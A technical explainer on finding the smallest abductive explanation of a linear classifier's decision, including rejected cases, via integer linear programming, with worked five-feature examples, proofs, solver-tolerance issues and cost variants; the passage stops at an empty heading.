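# Finding the smallest abductive explanation of a classifier's decision with integer linear programming

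## What is a minimum-size abductive explanation?

An abductive explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any one feature is removed. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the explanation consists of an income of 21,000 and two missed payments. The model then rejects every application with that income and two missed payments, regardless of age, address or savings. A single decision can have many such explanations, some longer than others. A minimum-size abductive explanation has the fewest features of any set that guarantees the decision. Short explanations are useful in practice because people find them easier to inspect, communicate and act on, according to *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026).

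An abductive explanation is guaranteed to hold for every possible input, unlike the explanations from better-known tools such as Anchors. Anchors also returns a rule of the form "if these features have these values, then this class", but it finds the rule by sampling inputs, so an input outside the sample may be an exception. The guarantee takes extra computation because it requires checking the rule against every possible input, and there are usually infinitely many. For one family of models, this check only requires computing a single sum.

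### Linear classifiers, and why their weights are not enough

A linear classifier multiplies each feature value x_j by a weight w_j, then adds the products and a constant b to get the linear score, s(x) = w·x + b. With two classes, +1 and −1, it predicts +1 when the score is above a threshold, usually zero, and −1 when it is below. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both work this way, but they are trained differently. Logistic regression is fitted so that 1/(1 + e^(−s)) can serve as the probability of class +1, while a support vector machine is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) showed that taking logarithms reduces naive Bayes, which multiplies probabilities, to much the same form.

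Each feature also has a domain, which is either an interval [l_j, u_j] or a list of allowed values. Without these limits, a feature with a nonzero weight could take any real value and move the score to any value, so every explanation would have to include it.

An explanation can't be read straight off the weights, because a feature with a smaller weight can guarantee a decision by itself when a feature with a larger weight cannot. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features, each with the domain [0, 1]. The weights are −0.8 and 2, and b = 0.05. The input (0.0526, 0.3) has the score −0.042 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.608, so its class is +1. If the first feature is fixed at 0.0526, the score is lowest when the second is 0. That score is −0.042 + 0.05 = 0.008, which is still positive, so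 the first feature alone guarantees the class. If the second feature is fixed at 0.3 instead and the first rises to 1, the score drops to −0.8 + 0.6 + 0.05 = −0.15 and the class flips.

A feature's importance to the explanation depends on how far the score could fall if the feature moved from its present value to the worst end of its domain. For this input, the first feature could lower the score by 0.758 and the second by only 0.6, because the second is already fairly close to its worst value. The reverse is true of the same model at the input (0.5, 0.9), where fixing only the second feature keeps the score at 1.05 or more, while fixing only the first lets it fall to −0.35. Rocha Filho and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained on the Iris flower data, where the explanation for one flower included the feature with the smallest of the four weights and omitted one with a larger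 weight.

### Sufficient, subset-minimal, minimum-size

An input's features can be split into a set E of fixed features, which keep their observed values, and the remaining free features, which may take any value in their domains. E is a sufficient set if the classifier gives the same decision for every combination of values of the free features. The set of all features is always sufficient, and adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient because fewer features can then vary.

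An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that is subset-minimal, meaning that if any one feature is removed, the remaining features no longer guarantee the classifier's decision. A sufficient set is minimum-size if no other sufficient set has fewer features. Every minimum-size set is also subset-minimal, since otherwise dropping a feature would give a smaller sufficient set. But a subset-minimal set is not always minimum-size, so finding the smallest explanation is a separate problem from finding a subset-minimal one.

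For a linear score, we can test whether E is sufficient using only the worst-case score bounds. The upper bound, s_max(E), is the highest score reachable with the features in E fixed. The score reaches it when every free feature with a positive weight is at the top of its domain and every free feature with a negative weight is at the bottom. Swapping the ends gives the lower bound, s_min(E). If the input belongs to class +1 and the threshold is zero, E is sufficient exactly when s_min(E) is above zero.

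Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced abductive explanations under the name PI-explanations in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. PI stands for prime implicant, a condition that implies a formula but no longer does so if any part of it is removed. Their method first compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, which grows exponentially in the worst case. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided this compilation in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Their method requires only that the model can be written as a set of constraints and that a solver can determine whether given feature values entail the prediction, so it also works for neural networks. The term "abductive" comes from abduction, the search for hypotheses that, together with a background theory, would entail an observation. In their setting, the feature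 values are the hypotheses, the model is the theory and the prediction is the observation.

Darwiche and Hirth then introduced "sufficient reason" in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), and Darwiche's *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) treats all three terms as synonyms. Two of them are still in common use, for example in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026). The word "smallest" can mislead in this literature. Shih, Choi and Darwiche describe a PI-explanation as a smallest set of features, but the formal definition, as Marques-Silva and colleagues state it, requires only subset-minimality. "Minimal explanation" also usually means subset-minimal. Authors who mean the fewest features tend to write "minimum-size" or "cardinality-minimal".

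### When the classifier declines to answer

Some classifiers have a reject option, which lets them abstain when the score doesn't clearly favor either class. Such a classifier has two thresholds, t− < t+. It answers +1 when the score is above t+ and −1 when the score is below t−. It rejects anything in between and passes the case to a human expert or another model. Chow, who introduced the idea, treated it as a trade-off between errors and rejections. One picks the thresholds that minimize the error rate plus w_r times the rejection rate, where w_r is the weight of a rejection relative to an error.

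A low penalty for rejection, w_r, produces a wide rejection region. With w_r = 0.24, a support vector machine that Rocha Filho and colleagues trained on vertebral column data had thresholds of −0.3334 and 0.8396. It rejected about 48% of the test cases and classified 90% of the rest correctly, compared with 76% when it had to classify every case. A specialist who receives so many rejected cases can reasonably ask what made a particular one doubtful.

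An explanation of a rejection has to do more work than an explanation of a class. If the classifier answered +1, a sufficient set must keep the lowest reachable score above t+, and the highest is of no concern. If it answered −1, the highest reachable score must stay below t−. These are one-limit conditions. For a rejected case there are two limits at once, s_min(E) ≥ t− and s_max(E) ≤ t+, because the free features must not be able to push the score out at either end. (Fernandes and Rocha write these inequalities as strict in their definition of a rejection and as non-strict in their integer program. The difference matters only for a score exactly on a threshold, which the rule above counts as rejected.)

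### An example with five features

The following classifier is small enough to check by hand. All five weights are 1, b = −15, and the thresholds are −8.2 and 8.2.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | [0, 10] | [0, 7] | [0, 7] | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| Observed value | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The observed values add up to 15, so the score is 0 and the classifier rejects the case. With every feature free, the score can range from −15 to 15. When a given set of features is fixed, the lowest possible score is the sum of their values minus 15, and the highest is that number plus the sum of the free features' upper limits.

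| Fixed features | Sum of fixed values | Most the free features can add | Range of the score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | 1 | 23 | −14 to 9 | no |
| {3} | 6 | 23 | −9 to 14 | no |
| {2, 3} | 7 | 16 | −8 to 8 | yes |
| {4, 5} | 3 | 24 | −12 to 12 | no |
| {1, 4} or {1, 5} | 6.5 | 17 | −8.5 to 8.5 | no |
| {1, 4, 5} | 8 | 14 | −7 to 7 | yes |

Both {2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} are sufficient, and removing any feature from either set lets the score cross a threshold. Both are therefore abductive explanations of the same rejection, though they share no features. Only {2, 3} is minimum-size. No single feature is sufficient, since fixing feature 1 alone leaves a score range of −10 to 10, and fixing feature 4 or 5 alone leaves −13.5 to 13.5. Fixing {1, 4, 5} keeps the score within 7 of zero, compared with 8 for {2, 3}, but minimum size depends only on whether the score stays within the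 thresholds and how many features are fixed.

There are four more abductive explanations here: {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. Five of the six explanations are larger than the minimum size.

### Finding an explanation by deletion

The standard way to find some abductive explanation is the deletion method, which Ignatiev and colleagues set out for models of any kind. It starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time, in some order. A feature stays free if the decision is still guaranteed, and otherwise it is fixed again. One pass is enough because a feature that could not be freed at its turn cannot be freed later. Later steps can only free more features, which widens the range of the score.

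In the example, suppose the method tries to free the features in the order 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. Freeing feature 2 leaves the score between −1 and 6, so it stays free. Freeing feature 3 as well widens the range to −7 to 7, which is still inside the thresholds. Freeing feature 1 too would widen it to −12 to 12, so feature 1 has to stay fixed. Features 4 and 5 also have to stay fixed, because freeing either one would give a range of −8.5 to 8.5. The method stops at {1, 4, 5}, a correct explanation with one more feature than necessary. It misses the smallest explanation because it freed feature 2 at the first step, when it had no reason to keep that feature fixed.

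Of the 120 possible orders, 48 end at {2, 3}, including the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The other 72 end at one of the three-feature sets. The method does not indicate whether the set it returns is the smallest.

Deletion takes little computation because it needs only one check per feature. For linear support vector machines with a reject option, Rocha Filho and colleagues did each check with a linear programming solver, using two queries for rejected cases. (When each feature ranges over its own interval, the two worst-case bounds would be enough for the check, and computing them takes only a few additions.) Guaranteeing minimum size is harder. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that, for models in general, finding a smallest explanation can take a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of features. One can try all 32 subsets of five features, but thirty features have more than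 a billion subsets.

### Integer programs and hard problems

A binary integer program is the usual tool for choosing a best subset without trying every one. It minimizes or maximizes a linear function of variables that can only be 0 or 1, subject to linear inequalities. For example, suppose we minimize z1 + z2 + z3 while requiring each pair of variables to add up to at least 1. At most one variable can be 0, so the minimum is 2. The linear relaxation lets each variable take any value from 0 to 1, and its minimum is 1.5, reached by setting all three to one half. No 0/1 solution can do better than the relaxation, so 1.5 is a useful lower bound even though an explanation can't include half a feature. Since the true minimum is a whole number, it must be at least 2. Solvers rely heavily on such bounds to discard groups of subsets at once.

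The relaxations are linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method established this, as Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

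Solving binary integer programs is, in general, NP-hard. Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that tens of thousands of problems, including the travelling salesman's tour, are reducible to one another, so either all of them have a fast method or none does. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as these. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. But NP-hardness describes the worst inputs as their size grows, and Fortnow allows that P and NP could differ while solvers still work perfectly well on the problems people care about. Fernandes and Rocha rely on that possibility when they use an integer programming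 solver, with one 0/1 variable for each feature, to find the smallest explanation of a rejection.

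## How is the choice of features written as an integer program?

An integer program needs a linear objective and linear constraints. Each feature j has a variable z_j, equal to 1 if the feature is fixed and 0 if it is free, and the objective is to minimize the sum of the z_j, which is the size of the explanation. The constraints are harder to write because they must ensure that the decision stays the same for every combination of values the free features could take, but two inequalities are enough when the classifier's score is linear.

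### The worst-case bounds as sums

Once the features in E are fixed, the score is the sum of the constant b, a known term w_j x_j for each fixed feature, and a term w_j x′_j for each free feature, where x′_j can be any value in [l_j, u_j]. The free features vary independently, so the score is highest when each free term is at its maximum. Fernandes and Rocha write α_j^max for the highest value that feature j's term can take and α_j^min for the lowest.

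| | w_j ≥ 0 | w_j < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| α_j^max | w_j u_j | w_j l_j |
| α_j^min | w_j l_j | w_j u_j |

With β_j = w_j x_j for the term at its observed value, the two bounds are plain sums:

s_max(E) = b + Σ_{j∈E} β_j + Σ_{j∉E} α_j^max

s_min(E) = b + Σ_{j∈E} β_j + Σ_{j∉E} α_j^min

Fixing a feature replaces α_j^max with β_j in the first sum, which lowers the highest reachable score by the upper gain, p_j = α_j^max − β_j. It also replaces α_j^min with β_j in the second sum, which raises the lowest reachable score by the lower gain, q_j = β_j − α_j^min. Neither gain can be negative, because β_j lies between the two extremes, and their sum is |w_j|(u_j − l_j). For a positive weight, p_j is the weight times the distance from the observed value to the top of the domain, and q_j is the weight times the distance to the bottom. For a negative weight, the two distances are swapped. In the two-feature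 model with weights −0.8 and 2, the possible drops of 0.758 and 0.6 were the lower gains of its two features.

These are the values for the five-feature example:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α_j^max | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| α_j^min | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β_j | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Upper gain p_j | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Lower gain q_j | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 |

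Features 2 and 3 have domains of the same width, but feature 2's value is near the bottom of its domain and feature 3's is near the top. Fixing feature 2 therefore prevents a large rise in the score but only a small fall, while fixing feature 3 prevents a large fall but only a small rise.

### The program for a rejected case

A rejected case needs s_max(E) ≤ t+ and s_min(E) ≥ t−. Fernandes and Rocha, whose method is called MINABRO, write both conditions in terms of the z_j:

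minimize Σ z_j

subject to b + Σ α_j^max + Σ z_j(β_j − α_j^max) ≤ t+

and b + Σ α_j^min + Σ z_j(β_j − α_j^min) ≥ t−

with every z_j equal to 0 or 1.

The sums run over all features. When z_j = 0, the last term vanishes and the feature keeps its worst-case contribution. When z_j = 1, the last term cancels the worst case and puts the observed contribution in its place. In the first constraint, b + Σ α_j^max is just s_max(∅), the highest score with nothing fixed, and the factor in brackets is −p_j. The second constraint simplifies in the same way, and the program becomes

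minimize Σ z_j

subject to Σ p_j z_j ≥ s_max(∅) − t+

and Σ q_j z_j ≥ t− − s_min(∅).

The right-hand side of each constraint is the most the score could overshoot a threshold with no features fixed, and the fixed features must together remove at least that much. Marques-Silva and colleagues had already written a program of this form in 2020 for classifiers without a reject option, which need only one constraint.

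In the example, s_max(∅) = 15 and s_min(∅) = −15, so with thresholds of ±8.2 both right-hand sides are 6.8:

5z1 + 6z2 + z3 + 1.5z4 + 1.5z5 ≥ 6.8

5z1 + z2 + 6z3 + 1.5z4 + 1.5z5 ≥ 6.8

No coefficient reaches 6.8, so one feature isn't enough. Four pairs satisfy the first constraint: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}. Four satisfy the second: {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. Only {2, 3} satisfies both, with coefficients that add up to 7 in each, so it is the unique minimum-size explanation.

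A solver would get the lower bound from the linear relaxation instead. The relaxation's minimum is about 1.51, with z1 set to 1 and z2 and z3 set to about 0.26 each. The size must therefore be at least 2, and the solver can stop once it finds {2, 3}.

It is often easier to think of these constraints as limits on the free features. Since s_max(∅) equals the observed score s(x) plus all the upper gains, the first constraint limits the total upper gain of the free features to t+ − s(x). The second limits their total lower gain to s(x) − t−. In the example the score is 0, so each total can be at most 8.2. With {2, 3} fixed, features 1, 4 and 5 are free, and both totals are 8.

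### Feasible points are exactly the sufficient sets

The program finds the smallest explanation only if its feasible points (the 0/1 choices that satisfy both constraints) correspond exactly to the sufficient sets. Fernandes and Rocha prove both directions of this correspondence.

Suppose first that z is feasible, and let E be the set of features with z_j = 1. Any input that agrees with the observed one on E has a score between s_min(E) and s_max(E). Since z is feasible, s_min(E) ≥ t− and s_max(E) ≤ t+, so the classifier rejects every such input and E is sufficient.

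Now suppose that E is sufficient, and set z_j = 1 for the features in E and 0 for the rest. Moving every free feature to the end of its domain that raises the score gives an allowed input that agrees with the observed input on E and has score s_max(E). Since E is sufficient, the classifier rejects this input too, so s_max(E) ≤ t+. The same argument with the opposite ends gives s_min(E) ≥ t−, so z is feasible.

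The second half of the proof assumes that the worst-case input can occur. If a rule links two features, such as years of employment not exceeding age, the worst-case combination may be impossible. The constraints are then too strict, so although every feasible point is still a sufficient set, the program may miss some smaller ones.

Feasible points correspond to sufficient sets, so the properties of sufficient sets carry over to the program. The program always has a solution because fixing every feature is feasible. Adding features to a feasible set keeps it feasible. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) note in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that the same holds for sufficient sets of any classifier. An optimal solution is subset-minimal, but other feasible points need not be. In the example, the set {1, 2, 3} is feasible but not subset-minimal, because the guarantee still holds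 without feature 1.

### Categorical features

The formulas so far assume numerical features, but the same program can include a categorical feature such as color, still with only one variable z_j. Marques-Silva and colleagues give each category its own contribution to the score. The feature's α_j^max is then the largest of these contributions, α_j^min is the smallest, and β_j is the contribution of the observed category.

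Software often stores a categorical feature as a one-hot group, with one 0/1 column per category and exactly one column equal to 1. It's a mistake to give each column its own z_j and the domain [0, 1]. Suppose the columns for red, blue and green have weights 2, −1 and 0.5. Treated separately, they can add as much as 2.5 to the score, but only for an object that is both red and green. The true maximum is 2, and the inflated bound can force extra features into the explanation.

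Separate columns also distort the count. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of smoking, which one-hot encoding splits into two features, "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". An explanation that includes both counts one fact twice. Using one variable per group solves both problems. In the color example, the group has α^max = 2, α^min = −1 and β = 0.5, so both of its gains are 1.5.

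Another option is to keep the columns and add the missing rule to the model. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) did this for tree ensembles by requiring exactly one column of each group to be true. With a linear score, taking the maximum and minimum over the group builds that rule into the bounds. The drawback is that a group variable can only fix the whole category, so it can't express a weaker condition, such as "not red", that might have been enough.

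### Scores exactly on a threshold

Fernandes and Rocha define a rejection with strict inequalities but use non-strict ones in their integer program. The non-strict inequalities match their classifier, which rejects scores equal to either threshold.

The difference can change the minimum size. If the thresholds in the example are ±8 instead of ±8.2, both right-hand sides become 7. The set {2, 3} totals exactly 7 in each constraint, and the score can range from −8 to 8, reaching both thresholds. The set is therefore sufficient under the classifier's rule and the program, and the minimum size is 2. Under the strict definition, no pair is sufficient and the minimum is 3, which {1, 4, 5} achieves with a range of −7 to 7.

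The classifier's rule should take precedence, because the explanation is supposed to describe what the classifier does. For rejected cases, this means the program is right and the definition is too strict. The inconsistency is more serious for classified cases. Fernandes and Rocha accept a set as an explanation of class +1 if the score can't fall below t+, but their classifier rejects inputs that score exactly t+. A set that lets the score fall to t+ would count as an explanation of +1 even though the classifier rejects one of the inputs it covers. The condition should instead require the score to stay strictly above t+.

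Exact ties are rare when the weights come from training on continuous data. They are much more likely in a scoring system with whole-number points, where many combinations of features have the same total.

### Solver tolerances and rounding

Even with the right inequality, a solver may not enforce it exactly. Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only about sixteen significant digits, so they accept small violations to allow for rounding errors. According to *Gurobi's Tolerances and User-Scaling*, Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, by default treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is at most 10⁻⁶, and a variable as an integer if it is within 10⁻⁵ of the nearest integer.

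Fernandes and Rocha ran their program with the default settings of PuLP, a Python library that passes problems to a separate solver. PuLP selects the open-source solver CBC by default when it is available. The documentation of the modeling system GAMS lists CBC's default tolerance as 10⁻⁷ for both constraint violations and integrality. *AIMMS's CBC MIP Integrality* lists 10⁻⁶ for integrality, so the default may depend on the software that calls the solver. The open-source solver HiGHS has a general feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁷ by default, but for integer programs it ignores any value the user sets for that tolerance and uses a separate one, according to *HiGHS's Feasibility and optimality*.

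These numbers are tiny compared with typical thresholds. The narrowest rejection region in Fernandes and Rocha's tests was 0.08 wide, or 800,000 times CBC's tolerance for violations. But they can still matter when a set's worst-case score is extremely close to a threshold, and with hundreds of features there are so many subsets that some will be.

The scale of the score also matters, because Gurobi's tolerances are absolute. Dividing all the weights, the constant and the thresholds in the example by a million would leave every decision unchanged. But the right-hand sides would shrink to 0.0000068, and {1, 4}, with a total of 0.0000065, would fall short by less than the tolerance. A solver could then return {1, 4}, although fixing features 1 and 4 does not guarantee the rejection. It is safer to rescale the score before solving so that the gains are far larger than the tolerance.

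A safety margin m protects against false solutions by requiring the upper gains to reach R + m instead of R = s_max(∅) − t+. Suppose the solver allows a constraint violation of up to τ and an error of up to δ in each variable. Rounding the variables to 0 or 1 can then lower Σ p_j z_j by at most δ Σ p_j, so m = τ + δ Σ p_j is enough, apart from a small addition for the solver's own rounding errors when it sums the terms. With Gurobi's defaults and the example's total upper gain of 15, this formula gives m = 0.000151. The lower constraint needs the same kind of margin.

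A strict inequality also needs a margin, since Gurobi doesn't accept strict inequalities. Within its tolerance, the solver can't distinguish < from ≤. (Excluding the boundary may also leave a problem with continuous variables without an optimum, but this can't happen with only 0/1 variables, because there are finitely many points.) The user therefore has to decide how far below the limit a value must be to count as below it. *AMPL's CBC Options* gives a default margin of 10⁻⁴ and advises keeping it at least as large as the solver's feasibility tolerance. With thresholds of ±8, a margin of 10⁻⁴ excludes {2, 3}, while one of 10⁻⁸ would probably allow it.

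A margin can also exclude a set that is sufficient, so the program may return an explanation that is larger than necessary. The alternative is to solve without a margin and then check the answer by computing s_max(E) and s_min(E) from their formulas, which takes one pass through the features. Every floating-point number is exactly equal to some fraction, so the check can avoid rounding by calculating with fractions.

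If the set E fails the check, none of its subsets can be sufficient. One can therefore add the constraint Σ_{j∉E} z_j ≥ 1, which requires at least one feature outside E to be fixed, and solve again. This excludes E and its subsets without excluding any sufficient set.

The check proves that the set is sufficient, but not that it is the smallest. That depends on the solver having correctly ruled out every smaller set, and *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) points out that floating-point solvers can't guarantee their results against accumulated rounding errors. Version 10 of the open-source solver SCIP has an exact mode for linear integer programs with rational data, which uses no tolerances. It can also record the steps of its proof in a certificate that an independent program can check. With the default settings the certificate is incomplete, and a separate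 script has to complete it before it can be checked (*SCIP's How to use the numerically exact solving mode*).

An attacker can exploit rounding to break guarantees for linear models in practice. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied certificates that no change to an input within a given distance alters its class. They searched for inputs that violated these certificates because of rounding, and succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers and up to 23% of the time on a linear support vector machine trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. These are the success rates of deliberate attacks, so they don't indicate how often a guarantee would fail by accident. They propose interval arithmetic as a remedy, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every calculation so that the true value always lies between them.

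Even if the explainer uses exact arithmetic, its explanation may not hold for the classifier in use, which normally computes its score in floating point. The order of the additions can then affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that, in neural network verification, a proof about the model with real-valued arithmetic may not hold for the deployed model, and that doing the proof in full precision doesn't help unless the deployed model also uses it. For a linear score, requiring a margin larger than the classifier's possible rounding error solves the problem.

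### The choice of domain

The program takes the domains as given, but they strongly affect the answer. Widening a feature's domain can raise its gains, and the free features then use up more of the room between the score and the thresholds. The minimum explanation size therefore either stays the same or grows.

Each feature's domain can be the full range of values the feature could take, so that the guarantee covers every possible input, including very unusual ones. The domain can also be the range observed in the data, which is usually narrower. Fernandes and Rocha scaled every feature to [0, 1] and used that interval as its domain. If the scaling maps the lowest value in the data to 0 and the highest to 1, this domain is the observed range, and the guarantee does not cover later inputs that fall outside it.

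An observed range also depends on its most extreme record. Suppose one record in the example has a value of 12 for feature 4, which expands the feature's domain from [0, 3] to [0, 12]. Its upper gain rises from 1.5 to 10.5, and the first right-hand side rises from 6.8 to 15.8. The upper gains of the other four features total only 13.5, so every explanation must now include feature 4. The smallest explanation grows from two features to three, such as {2, 3, 4}, although neither the classifier nor the explained input has changed.

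The domain can also be a small neighborhood of the input. Huang and Marques-Silva define explanations that only have to hold for inputs within a distance ε of the observed one. If the distance is the largest change in any single feature, each domain becomes the part of [l_j, u_j] between x_j − ε and x_j + ε, and the formulas for the bounds still apply. (Distances that combine the changes in several features, such as the sum of the changes, link the features and require a different worst-case calculation.) The minimum size in the example, with thresholds of ±8.2, depends on ε as follows:

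| ε | Right-hand sides | Minimum size | A smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.2 | 0 | none needed |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | none needed |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1 | {1} |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1 | {1} |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2 | {2, 3} |
| 6 or more | 6.8 | 2 | {2, 3} |

A negative right-hand side means that the score can't reach the threshold even with every feature free. The explanation is then the empty set, because no nearby input gets a different decision. At ε = 3 or 4, the smallest explanation is feature 1, which isn't in the smallest explanation for the full domains, so a local explanation is not always a subset of the global one.

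*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) also defines sufficiency within a distance ε of the input, but for neural networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks. Its integer program has a 0/1 variable for whether each feature is fixed, and its main constraint adds up worst-case losses that depend on ε. The lengths of two explanations are comparable only if they use the same domains, since a shorter explanation may give a weaker guarantee.

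### Costs, required features and further explanations

Many variations of the question need only a small change to the integer program. If some features are harder to understand or verify than others, one can give each feature a penalty c_j and minimize Σ c_j z_j. In the example, suppose feature 3 has a penalty of 3 and the others have a penalty of 1 each. Then {2, 3} has a total penalty of 4, while {1, 4, 5} has a total of 3 and becomes an optimal solution despite having more features. To choose among the smallest explanations, one can set each penalty to 1 plus a small extra amount, with all the extras adding up to less than 1. The solution then still has the fewest possible features, and the extras only break ties. However, the fast method of Marques-Silva and colleagues for the one-limit case requires all the penalties to be equal.

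Setting z_j = 1 forces feature j into the explanation, and setting z_j = 0 keeps it out. If the program has no solution when a set of features is kept out, every explanation needs at least one of them. In the example, the smallest explanation without feature 2 has three features. Without features 1 and 2, the total upper gain is 4, less than the required 6.8, so every explanation of this rejection includes feature 1 or feature 2.

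Forcing a feature into the solution can make the result redundant. With z1 = 1, the minimum size is 3 and {1, 2, 3} is one of the optimal solutions, but it isn't an abductive explanation because feature 1 can be dropped. If the result has to be subset-minimal, the type of constraint used to find further explanations can also exclude such solutions.

After finding an explanation E, one adds the constraint Σ_{j∈E} z_j ≤ |E| − 1, where |E| is the number of features in E. At least one feature of E must then be free, which rules out E and every larger set that contains it. The next solution is also an abductive explanation, because any smaller sufficient set within it would satisfy all the added constraints too, and the program would have returned that set instead.

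Repeating this lists the explanations from smallest to largest. In the example, the first solution is {2, 3}, and the constraint z2 + z3 ≤ 1 excludes it. The next five solutions are the three-feature explanations, in an order that depends on the solver. After six such constraints the program has no solution, which proves that the list is complete. Listing every explanation is not always practical, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of features, and each one requires solving another integer program.

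## When does sorting the features find the smallest explanation?

Sorting is enough when the classifier has assigned the input to a class, because the score then only has to stay on one side of one threshold. For class +1, the program has a single constraint:

minimize Σ z_j

subject to Σ q_j z_j > t+ − s_min(∅)

with every z_j equal to 0 or 1.

The right-hand side is the required gain. Each fixed feature adds one to the size of the explanation, whatever its gain. The method therefore fixes features in descending order of lower gain and stops as soon as their total lower gain exceeds the required gain. For class −1 it uses the upper gains instead, and the required gain is s_max(∅) − t−.

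In the five-feature model, the input (10, 7, 7, 1, 1) has values that add up to 26, so its score is 11 and its class is +1. Every weight is 1 and every domain starts at 0, so the lower gains equal the observed values. The required gain is 8.2 + 15 = 23.2.

| Features fixed | Total gain | Lowest reachable score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −15 |
| {1} | 10 | −5 |
| {1, 2} | 17 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 24 | 9 |

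The method stops at {1, 2, 3}, because 24 is the first total above 23.2.

### Why the highest gains are enough

Suppose the method stops after fixing k features. The sum of the k − 1 highest gains then doesn't exceed the required gain, or the method would have stopped earlier. No other set of k − 1 features has a higher total, and neither does any smaller set, because gains are never negative. Every sufficient set therefore has at least k features. Fernandes and Rocha prove the result this way.

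Marques-Silva and colleagues use a swap instead. If a smallest explanation lacks the feature with the highest gain, replacing any of its features with the missing one keeps the size the same and doesn't lower the total gain, so the new set is also sufficient. Repeating the swap for the second-highest gain, and so on, produces the set that sorting finds. This set has the highest total gain of any set of its size, so among the smallest explanations it also keeps the score furthest from the threshold.

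Computing the gains and adding them up each take one pass through the features. Sorting takes O(n log n) time, or roughly 7,500 comparisons for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The deletion method also finds a smallest explanation here if it tries to free the features in ascending order of gain, because once one feature's gain is too large for it to be freed, the same is true of every later feature.

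The proof works for any threshold. Marques-Silva and colleagues gave it for classifiers without a reject option, where the threshold is zero. For classifiers with a reject option, Fernandes and Rocha replace zero with t+ for class +1 and with t− for class −1, and keep the rest of the argument. With a threshold of zero, the required gain in the example would be 15, and features 1 and 2 would be enough. With the reject option, the explanation needs a third feature because it must rule out rejection as well as the opposite class.

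The input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) has a score of −12 and belongs to class −1. Its upper gains are 9, 6, 6, 3 and 3, and the required gain is again 23.2. The three highest gains total only 21, so an explanation needs at least four features. Features 4 and 5 have the same gain, so {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5} are both smallest explanations.

Few other models make the smallest explanation so easy to find. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) independently showed that for linear models with 0/1 features, checking the k most important features is enough to decide whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists. They also proved that this problem is NP-complete for decision trees, which people often consider easy to interpret. The difficulty for trees is in finding the smallest abductive explanation, since finding some abductive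 explanation takes only polynomial time (*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, 2025).

### Unequal costs

Sorting may fail if features have different costs. The task is then a knapsack problem, which is to choose the items with the largest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Here the items are features, and choosing one means leaving it free. Its value is the cost saved, and its weight is its gain. The weight limit is the distance from the score to the threshold.

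For the earlier input (10, 7, 7, 1, 1), with a threshold of zero, suppose feature 1 costs 5, perhaps because it requires an expensive medical test, and the others cost 1 each. Sorting by gain gives {1, 2}, which costs 6. Sorting by gain per unit of cost puts features 2 and 3 first, but their total of 14 falls short of 15, so the method adds feature 1, for a total cost of 7. The cheapest sufficient set is {2, 3, 4, 5}, which costs 4.

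The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, but it is manageable when the costs are small whole numbers. A program can build a table of the highest gain that any set of features can reach at each possible total cost. It updates the table one feature at a time, then finds the lowest cost whose gain meets the requirement. If costs range from 1 to 5, for example, the table for n features has at most 5n + 1 entries.

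### Naive Bayes and other additive scores

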